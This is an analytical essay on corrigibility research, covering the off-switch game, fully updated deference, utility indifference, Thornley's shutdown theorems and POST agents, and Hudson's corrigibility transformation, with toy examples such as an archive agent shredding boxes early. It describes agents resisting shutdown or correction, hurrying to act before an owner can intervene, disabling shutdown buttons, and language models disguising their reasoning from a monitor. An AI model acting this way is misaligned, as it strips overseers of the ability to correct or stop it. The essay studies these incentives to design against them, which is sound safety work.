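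The agent cannot obey only present commands, because every command is in the past by the time it acts. Nor can a later command take priority just because the owner knows more when she gives it. She usually knows more on Tuesday than she did on Monday, but people also forget things, and by the same reasoning the agent could refuse Tuesday's command because she would know still more on Friday. The agent also should not simply act on its own judgment of what she really wants, since it might decide that her commands are poor evidence of that and stop following them.

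According to one recent answer, a later command must be able to override an earlier one because the principal would otherwise lose the ability to correct the agent, which corrigibility requires her to keep. Being newer does not in itself give a command authority. An agent that gave every command equal weight would fail the corrigibility requirement. After 364 requests for apples, the principal would have to ask for oranges 365 times before requests for oranges outnumbered those for apples.

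Max Harms, who proposes building AI systems whose only goal is corrigibility, has left open whether a command the agent strongly expects should carry any weight before it arrives. If an expected command had the same force as an actual one, the café agent would buy oranges on Monday, and the owner could not get apples on a day when she wanted them. If it had no weight, the agent could sign the season's order for a payment of 5.

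She must be able to correct the agent, which suggests a middle course. The agent buys what she asked for on Monday and uses its forecast only to decide how to buy it. With an 80 per cent chance of a change, keeping the choice open is worth 86.4 to her, so the agent should turn down any smaller payment for signing. If she tells it to sign anyway, the forecast is a reason to warn her but not to refuse.

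It is less clear how quickly a correction has to take effect. Every agent takes some time to respond, and a millisecond's delay is harmless, but a delay of a century would leave the principal with no control. In the café, each week's delay leaves the owner 12 worse off, because she gets unwanted apples instead of oranges. An agent that takes nine weeks to switch leaves her with the same number of unwanted apples as one that signed the season's order on Monday and obeyed her instantly on Tuesday. Hurrying can therefore have the same effect as a long delay, even if the agent never disobeys.

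Commands to ignore later commands are harder still. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Parfit considers a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, Parfit thinks the troops should retreat despite the first order. But he makes an exception for clouded judgement, so someone who has asked a friend never to give them cigarettes cannot cancel the request by begging for one.

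To apply this exception, an agent would have to judge when its principal was thinking clearly, and it could then dismiss any correction as a lapse. But an agent that never applied it would not help Alice. She could instead tell the assistant to refuse fast food unless she has given a day's notice, which would help her resist a craving and still let her change her mind. This would not have helped the nobleman, who wanted to bind himself for life.

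## When not knowing what the principal wants is a reason to wait

Most of the agents described so far know exactly what they want, so a revision can only hinder them. But an agent that wants whatever its principal wants, and isn't sure what that is, has a reason to wait for her decision because it can learn from it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot whose plan is worth *u* to a human. The human knows *u*. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but has only a rough idea of *u*. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth 0. A human who chooses well allows the plan only if *u* is positive. Acting at once is therefore worth E[*u*], the average value of the plan, and waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], the average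 with every loss replaced by zero.

Suppose the owner of the archive is in a meeting, and a shredding truck is parked outside. The agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would be glad to have the old boxes destroyed, a gain of 10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would regret it, a loss of 10. Shredding the boxes now is worth 2 on average. Waiting for her answer is worth 6, because she will say no if shredding would hurt her. As in the valley example, the gain comes from learning more before an irreversible step.

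Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses well, waiting is never worse than acting. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the plan is good.

This result depends on why the owner says no. The earlier models treated revisions as arriving at random, however good the work was. If she turned down 40 per cent of plans regardless of their merits, waiting would be worth only 1.2 and the agent would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a refusal to a lightning strike. Two agents that expect the same owner to refuse equally often may therefore behave in opposite ways if only one of them treats her refusal as evidence about the plan.

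### How long the agent will wait

The truck may leave before the owner answers. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth only (1 − *q*) times as much, and the agent does better to act when

*q* > 1 − E[*u*]/E[max(*u*, 0)].

| Chance she would be glad | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the truck stays | Agent acts if the chance of the truck leaving is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | never acts |
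| 60% | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A confident agent therefore has little reason to wait. If the truck leaves at a constant rate of 0.1 an hour, an agent that is 60 per cent sure will wait up to 11 hours for an answer, while one that is 95 per cent sure will wait only about 32 minutes. An agent is more willing to wait when a mistake would cost the owner more. If that cost is 100 instead of 10, an agent that is 95 per cent sure waits unless the chance of losing the truck is above about 53 per cent.

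Asking also takes up the owner's time. If she would lose more than 0.5 by leaving her meeting to answer, an agent that is 95 per cent sure should not ask. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, and is so annoying that it is practically useless. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In this framework, an agent serves a goal that only the human knows.) They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since an agent that asks only when it has real doubts may be more desirable than one that always asks.

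Freedman and Gleave also show that the incentive to obey can fail when the game has many rounds. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 a round and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot does better to stay on and propose the other action, since it has 99 rounds left to be useful. They restore the incentive by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down". A human who chooses well would then order a shutdown only if the robot had nothing worthwhile left to propose.

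### An agent that has finished learning

An agent that keeps learning what its principal wants will move down the table and become less willing to wait. This is the starting point of the "problem of fully updated deference", an objection associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that thinks one of three goals is the right one. It pursues one of them until it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, then concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two, each equally likely. Suppose that full success at the right goal is worth 100, success at a wrong one is worth nothing, and people would achieve 70 on their own. The AI can expect only 50 if it picks one of the two remaining goals or divides its effort evenly between them, so it prefers to shut down and leave the job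 to people.

But the agent might also avoid the shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it. If it expects to achieve 95 this way, it will resist. The prospect of learning later is enough to make shutdown unattractive now, even if the agent hasn't learned anything yet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal.

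An agent that cannot avoid being stopped can do something similar by hurrying. While the owner is in her meeting, the archive agent could read her old emails, which it believes reveal her wishes correctly 95 per cent of the time. If they indicate that she wants the boxes gone, its confidence that she does rises from 60 to about 97 per cent. It will then act if the chance of the truck leaving is above about 3.5 per cent. Before reading the emails, it would have waited unless that chance was above 67 per cent.

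This is no problem for the owner if the agent's confidence is justified, since she presumably wants an assistant that can work out some things for itself. But suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure of plans that turn out well only 60 per cent of the time. If the truck has a 10 per cent chance of leaving, the agent acts and the owner gets 2 on average, compared with 5.4 if it had waited.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on the subject between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Russell replied that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out better ones. If they had ruled out the true goal but allowed one that differed from it by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they could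 achieve unaided. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself a plan, so the agent would ask permission for it unless it was sure that observing was harmless, and a robot blocking a railway line while it watched could not be sure of that.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the agent far from human values at that point. Nobody would need to switch off an agent with a perfect rule, but an agent with a mistake in its rule would not let anyone correct the mistake. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, thought the central question was whether an agent could form a mistaken view of what people want that nobody could correct.

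Russell's reply seems right for an agent whose designers considered a wide enough range of goals. But people want an off-switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong, and uncertainty is a poor safeguard if it fails in that case.

### A mistake in the agent's reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of such a mistake. An agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has put the wrong sign in the agent's reward function, so that it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty agent prefers the risky path in either case, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to listen to the human. The loss of 50 therefore happens 5 per cent of the time, which is an average loss of 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than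 2, the agent is not worth using, whatever instructions the human gives.

Letting the human order a shutdown partway down the risky path does not help, because the faulty agent ignores the order. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey, the human can tell it to take the safe path and shut it down if it doesn't, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the agent can reach the same outcome by a route that avoids the point where the human can stop it, a faulty agent takes that route and the average is negative again. It doesn't have to disobey the order because it acts before the human can give it, like the archive agent that shreds before the owner speaks.

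Such faults may be hard to detect by testing how well the agent predicts its principal. Carey describes an agent that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and treats them as a single action. It passes the test because it correctly predicts that the human will take "the action" every time, but once it is free to choose, it always takes the worse one.

An agent can also lock in a choice before it asks, for instance by loading the truck first, so that unloading it would be worse for the owner than losing the paper. Carey and Everitt guard against this by requiring an agent to be "cautious", which means that shutting it down never leaves people worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. They prove that an agent benefits people on average if it is cautious, obeys shutdown orders, and ensures that people ask for a shutdown whenever they should.

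### Principals who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be reckless to offer such a young passenger a prominent button for turning the car off.

Suppose the archive owner gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*. Waiting is worth 6 − 10*ε* to an agent that is 60 per cent sure of its plan, and 9.5 − 10*ε* to one that is 95 per cent sure. The first agent waits only if the owner is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, and the second only if she is wrong less than 5 per cent. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

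Neth (2025) reaches a similar result in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, with an assistant that is considering booking a hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant does better to book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer will not reflect what she wants, for example because it mishears her or she is deceiving herself.

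Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. An assistant that can hear Alice's answer and then ignore it never expects to do worse by listening, as long as listening is free. But if her answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time, this assistant will book the hotel whatever she says. So an agent that consults its principal may still be unwilling to obey her. Some agents, such as those that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, may even avoid asking because the answer could mislead them.

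People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues capture this by assuming that the human allows a plan with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*u*/*β*)),

where a higher *β* means more mistakes. With *β* at 5, she lets through 27 per cent of plans that would cost her 5, but only 2 per cent of those that would cost her 20. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a simple rule for an agent whose beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. It waits when *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. Above that range it acts, and below it the agent switches itself off. With *β* at 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the agent waits if it expects the plan to be worth up to 10. If it learns enough to halve the standard deviation, the limit falls to 2.5.

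Designers could make the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants, so that it waits more. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this, the agent became less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. But in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human who sometimes confuses options of similar value, and find that an agent will leave its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

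### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to the plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) consider a human who wants to delete some files and an agent that writes the code to do it. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code is equally likely to suit either version. Only the human knows which version the computer runs, and only the agent knows which version the code suits.

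| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the human does best to say yes only on version 2.0, and this is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent asks only about code for 2.0, which might crash the computer, and runs code for 1.0 without asking, since that can lose at most 1.

If the agent could tell the human which code it had written, the human would always choose correctly, which would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it knows loses nothing by always leaving the decision to the human. But when it can pass on only part of what it knows, the best arrangement may be for it to ask the human less often than it would if it could say nothing. Giving the human more information can also mean that the agent should ask less often.

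The human does not lose from this on average, because both sides in the model want the same thing. But an agent that runs code without asking may look to an onlooker just like one that is hurrying.

### Several agents

An agent may also act early because it expects another agent to. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each country scores 6. If one acts while the other waits, the one that acts scores 4 and the other 2. If both act, each scores 3. Either system would wait if the other were switched off or if it expected the other to wait. But if it thinks the chance of the other acting is above two-thirds, it does better to act too.

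Agents can also lose the incentive to wait when they are not rivals. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that would wait alone also wait together if all the agents and the human share the same payoff and the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Small departures from these conditions can change the result. Suppose *σ* and *β* are both 1, so that an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth up to 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 waits when it is alone. But if its action would be worth an extra 0.15 when another agent also acts, and it expects the other agent to act, it expects 0.55 in total and acts without asking.

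In the truck example, competition makes the agent more likely to lose the truck by waiting. Suppose other firms' agents also want it, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of taking it before the owner answers. An agent that is 60 per cent sure of its plan will wait if it has ten rivals but act if it has eleven. An agent that is 95 per cent sure will act if it has even one rival.

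## Designs that make an agent indifferent to being interrupted

An agent that defers because it is unsure what its principal wants may stop deferring once it becomes confident, even if it is wrong. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that make the agent indifferent to interruption, whatever its goal. Most of these designs aim to remove the agent's motive to prevent or cause an interruption, such as a motive to block the off-switch or to get someone to press it. An agent without such a motive may still have a reason to finish before it is interrupted, so each design needs a separate check for that.

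### Paying the agent for a revision

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in their paper on corrigibility. When a revision arrives, this design adjusts the agent's score to equal exactly what the agent expected to score by carrying on. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent a revision or to cause one.

The agent also has no reason to hurry. In the revision-rate model, an agent that keeps a fraction *k* of what it expected after a revision discounts at the combined rate *r* + *h*(1 − *k*), where *h* is the revision rate. Accurate compensation makes *k* equal to one, so *h* drops out. With the figures used before, the agent works at its ordinary speed of 0.95 whether the owner revises once a decade or once a day. This calculation applies Armstrong's idea to that model and is not his own.

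The agent's compensation for a revision has to be accurate. If the owner revises at a rate of 0.4 a week and the agent receives half of what it expected, its best speed is 1.57. If it receives 20 per cent too much, its best speed is 0.44. At 25 per cent too much, it does best to work as slowly as possible and wait for the revision.

Even an accurate payment has side effects. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that Armstrong's agents behave as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down, so they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. If its phone line goes dead on Tuesday, the archive agent gains nothing by reporting the fault, even though the owner may be trying to call. Such agents also make long-term investments that they will probably never get to use. In the earlier example, such an agent would pay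 up to 10*y* for the labour-saving machine even when the risk of revision makes it worth only 2*y*.

Soares and colleagues identified another problem, which they called managing the news. Suppose the designers set the payment in advance, at the average score the agent expects in weeks when nobody stops it. On Tuesday the agent will learn whether the scanner can handle old paper. It will finish 500 boxes if the scanner works and 100 if it fails, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the owner's decision doesn't depend on the scanner, the average is 300. But the agent could arrange on Monday for someone to stop it whenever the scanner fails. Only the good weeks would then run to the end, which would raise both the average in those weeks and the payment to 500.

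Setting the compensatory reward at the moment of revision would remove this opportunity, because the agent knows about the scanner by then. But the compensatory reward would still depend on what the agent believes. Hudson (2026) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that utility indifference gives an agent an incentive to manipulate its own beliefs so that it falsely expects a high reward.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

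Orseau and Armstrong (2016) considered interruptions during training. If people often interrupt an agent, it may learn to avoid the situations in which they do so. For example, an archive agent whose owner usually stopped the shredder on Wednesdays might learn to shred on Tuesdays.

Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns to do. They showed that Q-learning has this property and that a modified version of SARSA can have it too. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, so a later interruption does not lower the value the agent assigns to waiting. The agent therefore does not learn to avoid the interruption or hurry to finish before it.

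This works when the interruption replaces the agent's own action. If the owner locks the shredder room instead, the lock is part of the agent's world, and the agent can learn to reach the room before she locks it. Hudson also notes that the method requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. That may suit a simple robot in training, but a capable agent can probably represent both.

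Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) adds a term to the agent's utility function that cancels the expected effect of a change of goal. In Holtman's simulated factory, an agent without this term lobbies people to postpone pressing a button that will change its goal. Lobbying gives the agent more time under its present goal, while hurrying lets it do more in the time it has. If the cancelling term is exact, the agent gains nothing from either, for the same reason as with Armstrong's compensating reward. Thornley objects that both designs make the agent act as if it were certain to keep running.

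### Why patient agents care about the off-switch

Thornley's three theorems show how hard it is to make an agent indifferent without a special device of this kind. The first theorem is that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Most of the conditions are modest, such as the requirement that the agent think at least one step ahead.

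The second theorem is that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. That gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts in lives of the same length, and its preferences are complete and consistent, it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, so it has a reason to influence the button.

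The third theorem concerns what the agent will pay. Write ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ for a life in which the agent achieves *i* in the first period and *j* in the second. An agent is patient, in Thornley's sense, if for some sacrifice *e* and some multiples *k* and *l* it prefers

⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to ⟨*i*, *j*⟩, and ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩.

The agent will give up *e* now to gain *ke* later, and it will not take an extra *e* now if that means losing *le* later. If it likes the longer life ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ at least as much as achieving *i* and then shutting down, it must strictly prefer ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to achieving *i* and shutting down, so it will give up *e* in the first period to avoid the shutdown. If it likes shutting down after *i* at least as much as the longer life, it must strictly prefer shutting down to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩, so it will forgo *e* to bring the shutdown about.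 The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice for a given later gain.

In Thornley's example, the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, which requires little patience. It is also indifferent between shutting down after the first period and continuing through a second in which it discovers nothing. So the agent will give up all 50 facts in the first period if this prevents a shutdown and lets it discover 101 in the second. It would give up as many as 90 with a discount factor of 0.9 per period, but no more than 30 with a factor of 0.3.

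One possible design is to train agents to be impatient. Thornley calls this promising but warns that any degree of impatience makes an agent less useful, and that an agent with any patience left will still be willing to give something up to influence the shutdown button. A further difficulty is that impatience itself gives the agent a reason to finish early.

The revision-rate model shows how large this effect can be. Raising an agent's impatience from 0.1 to 1 raises its speed from 0.95 to 2.61 if its owner never revises, and from 1.97 to 2.95 if she revises at 0.4 a week. The prospect of revision adds much less to the more impatient agent's speed, so that agent hurries less in the strict sense. It is also less willing to fight over the off-switch, but it leaves the owner less time to use it, because it finishes the job in about two and a half days instead of three and a half. The chance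 that she changes her mind in time falls from 18 to 13 per cent.

Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that this aversion was general or strong enough, since an agent can interfere in so many ways. Even a perfect aversion to tampering would not stop the archive agent from shredding early, because shredding early does not interfere with the button.

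### Preferences only between lives of equal length

The second and third theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes training agents that violate this assumption by having preferences between lives that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between lives that end at different times. Thornley calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

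Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A customer might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The customer's preferences are incomplete, because adding chips improves the mint without making the customer prefer it to pistachio. For a POST agent, no improvement is large enough to make it prefer a life of one length to a life of another.

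Outside training, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it will be shut down, but it can change the odds. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown. If it allows the shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of an early shutdown with one paperclip made and a 10 per cent chance of a later one with three. Resisting reverses these odds but leaves it with one fewer paperclip in either case. The expected totals are 1.2 for allowing and 1.8 for resisting, so an ordinary agent resists. Thornley proves that a POST agent that meets one further condition allows the shutdown, because it then has one more paperclip whether the shutdown comes early or late. The condition is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls the result Neutrality.

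Neutrality does not apply when one option is better for short lives and another for long ones, as with most investments. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, covers these cases. Suppose two options *X* and *Y* both give some probability to every length in the same finite set *I*, and to no other length. Let *X*ᵢ be what *X* offers if the agent's life has length *i*, and let *u*ᵢ be the agent's expected utility for prospects of that length. The agent always chooses *X* over *Y* if

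Σ *u*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) > Σ *u*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ),

where both sums run over the lengths in *I*. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the option. A Neutrality+ agent leaves these probabilities out, so it gains nothing by changing them.

Trainers can make the agent treat some lengths as likelier than others by choosing the scale of each *u*ᵢ, although the formula seems to treat all lengths as equally likely. For example, if an extra dollar in a life of one length counts for as much as an extra 50 cents in a life of another, an agent that earns money will act as if the first length were half as likely as the second. Trainers set the scales by training the agent to be indifferent between particular pairs of gambles. Whatever the scales, all Neutrality+ agents act as if they could not affect the chances of the different lengths.

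### Whether such an agent still finishes early

Thornley compares a Neutrality+ agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would not pay for a doctor, but might still hurry to finish a novel. How much they hurried would depend on how soon they expected to die, while how much the agent hurries depends on the weights its trainers chose.

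Thornley does not apply the condition to speed, but the archive example shows what it implies. Suppose training gives equal weight to a shutdown at the end of each day from Monday to Friday. Scanning everything first finishes 500 boxes if the agent lasts until Friday evening and none otherwise, an average of 100. Going box by box finishes between 90 and 450, depending on the day of the shutdown, an average of 270. The agent therefore shreds as it goes. It scans first only if training puts more than about 82 per cent of the weight on Friday and divides the rest equally among the other days.

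The calculation does not include the owner's actual chance of stopping the agent, so an agent with equal weights starts shredding on Monday even if she credibly promises never to stop it. The owner still loses her paper, although this behavior is closer to an impatience built in during training than to hurrying.

In the revision-rate model, the weights replace *h*. The table below shows what different weights imply for an agent with an impatience of 0.1.

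| Shutdown rate implied by the weights (per week) | Best speed | Most the agent would pay for a machine that saves *y* a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 10*y* |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.1*y* |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 5*y* |
| 0.4 | 1.97 | 2*y* |

Trainers can make the agent work at close to its ordinary pace by putting nearly all the weight on long lives. But the agent will then buy expensive machines even when its owner is about to stop it, which is one of Thornley's complaints about Armstrong's and Holtman's designs. If trainers instead choose weights that match the real chance of a shutdown, the agent invests sensibly but finishes as early as an agent with no safeguard. Any weight on short lives also favours taking irreversible steps first, just as a real risk of revision does.

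POST also covers only shutdown. If the owner tells the agent on Wednesday to keep the paper and leaves it running until Friday, its life is as long as it would have been without the new instruction. An agent that wants empty boxes can therefore still prefer a life in which the owner never gives that instruction, and may give something up to prevent it or to finish before it comes. Thornley shows that a neutral robot will wait for a gap in the traffic, because being hit by a car is not a shutdown. By the same reasoning, it can guard against a new instruction. Thornley suggests that similar conditions might be useful beyond shutdown. One could try measuring a life's length up to the first revision of any kind, though nobody seems to have tested this.

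Neutral agents can also "manage the news" by making a long life more likely to be a profitable one. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin toss promises the agent more money. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings given a long life from $2.50 to $3.33. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1. Thornley expects such arrangements to be costly enough in practice that agents will rarely make them.

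### Training tests and lost performance

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues reduce the reward each time an agent repeats a length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. Because the agent cannot tell which lengths it has already chosen, it does best to choose at random.

They first tested this on simple agents in 2025. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, continued the work and extended it to language models. As Thorstad describes the gridworld experiments, an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins and can step on a button that gives it more time. Cullen and colleagues score its neutrality by

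−Σ Pr(*l*)·log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the chance that it ends up with a game of length *l*. With two possible lengths, the score is highest, at 1, when the agent chooses each half the time. They score its usefulness by the share of the available coins it collects, given the length of the game. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

These gridworld results show that the training can make an agent choose randomly between lengths. They do not show that the agent will refuse to give something up for better odds of a longer life. Thornley derives that claim from further assumptions. The two scores also don't measure whether the agent finishes early when it doesn't know how long it has.

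Thorstad objects that such agents perform worse, because a longer life is often worth having. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 9, an ordinary agent presses the button to get the long game and collects 9, while a neutral one averages 5. Both get the maximum score for usefulness, since each collects every coin available in the time it has. Thorstad notes that making the long game richer can increase the loss without limit. With only two possible lengths, though, the loss is never more than half of what the ordinary agent collects.

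A defender could reply that random choice belongs mainly to training, since real options usually change only the odds of shutdown, but the loss still occurs with such options in another form. In Thornley's own example, an agent that earns money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2. If it works, it is 99 per cent likely to survive and earn another $100. If it steals, it is 99 per cent likely to be shut down first. Working is worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

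Thornley accepts this as a drawback but argues that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. That is a reasonable answer if the user can return the money. It is weaker in the archive case, where a neutral agent would ignore the chance that the shredder's noise will prompt the owner to stop it. The owner would find out sooner than if the agent had been discreet, but retraining would not restore the shredded documents.

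Hudson adds that the design falls short of full corrigibility because it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. An agent that has just received the command may therefore give full weight to what it could do afterwards.

### Rewarding the agent as if it could refuse

Hudson's own design, the corrigibility transformation, starts by letting the agent refuse updates without penalty. Each action then specifies both what the agent does in the world and whether it accepts or refuses any update that arrives meanwhile. An agent that can refuse this way has no reason to use effort or resources to block updates by other means.

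The design then removes the reason to refuse. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) be the total future reward the agent expects under its original goal if, in situation *s*, it takes action *a* and refuses updates. The new reward is

*Q*(*s*, *a*₀) + *δ* if the agent accepts updates, and *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) if it refuses,

where *δ* is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before it acts, and cares only about the present step. It therefore takes the action that would be best if it could refuse updates, and accepts them anyway. Because its reward has already arrived, it also gains nothing by tampering with its goal or beliefs afterwards.

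In the revision-rate model, this has the same effect on speed as Armstrong's payment. The agent values each action as if no update could take effect, so *h* drops out and it works at 0.95. Hudson also defines a stricter property, interruptibility, under which the chance that an update will cut an action short never changes which action is best. An agent without this property might break the work into quick steps to finish each one before the owner could step in. Hudson reports that transformed goals give agents an incentive to allow such interruptions.

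The protection covers only updates that arrive through channels the designers have specified. If the owner changes their mind an average of 0.4 times a week, but a quarter of the time pulls the plug instead of using a specified channel, the agent still takes into account an interruption risk of 0.1 a week, and its best speed is 1.31. Owners would therefore do well to use a specified channel every time.

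Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance, but the comparison covers only the time before the first update signal. It therefore leaves out the cost of an expensive machine that the agent bought a week before the signal and that nobody needs afterward. Like Armstrong's agent, a transformed agent with an impatience of 0.1 would pay up to 10*y* for the machine.

In one of Hudson's gridworld experiments, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in two versions of the grid, close to the maximum possible. Ordinary agents accepted it in less than 10 per cent. Agents that could not refuse the signal usually pushed a button to disable it first. But limited training partly explains the gap between the transformed agents and the others. Even some agents that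 would have received four times as much reward for shutting down as for reaching the goal accepted shutdown in only about 9 per cent of runs.

*Corrigibility Transformation* also reports tests on language models writing code, with the design given as instructions in the prompt. The instructions sharply reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. This result is about avoiding shutdown, so it doesn't show whether the same instructions would change how fast a model works.

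A transformed agent may still do permanent damage before an update arrives, as Hudson acknowledges. In the original archive example, the agent scans everything before shredding only because switching between machines wastes time. If the room were so small that shredding each box right after scanning it saved an hour a day, the agent would start shredding on Monday, even if it knew that the owner would probably call on Wednesday to save the paper. Hudson leaves it to designers to include the value of keeping the owner's options open in the agent's original goal.

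## Promises, notice and review dates

A principal who cannot redesign her agent can still change what it expects from her. In the archive example, the agent shreds early because a technician is coming on Wednesday evening to change its goal. Suppose the owner would be happy for it to shred 400 of the 500 boxes once her lawyer has picked out the contracts. Working box by box, the agent shreds 270 boxes before the technician arrives, including about half the contracts. If it waited, it could shred 400 boxes and she could keep every contract.

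But by Thursday the agent will want to preserve paper, and nothing will require its principal to have any shredded. Given its present goal, the agent should wait only if it thinks she is more than 67.5 per cent likely to keep her promise. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, she would have to promise 540 boxes to make waiting worthwhile, and she has only 500.

### When power is about to shift

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over and some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. One reason is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour the division later.

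In Powell's model, two parties divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. With a discount factor of *δ* per period, the whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*). At time *t*, party 1 can use force to secure a share worth *M*₁(*t*), and party 2 can secure *M*₂(*t*), though force destroys part of the total.

Suppose party 1 is about to become stronger. It can offer party 2 all of this period's benefit, plus whatever remains later once party 1 has taken as much as it could then secure by force. A larger promise would not be credible, because party 1 would later do better to fight than to pay. The offer is therefore worth at most

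1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)].

If that is less than *M*₂(*t*), party 2 uses force now. Rearranged, the condition is

*δM*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus that remains after each party has what it could secure by force. The weakening party acts when the shift is larger than the surplus.

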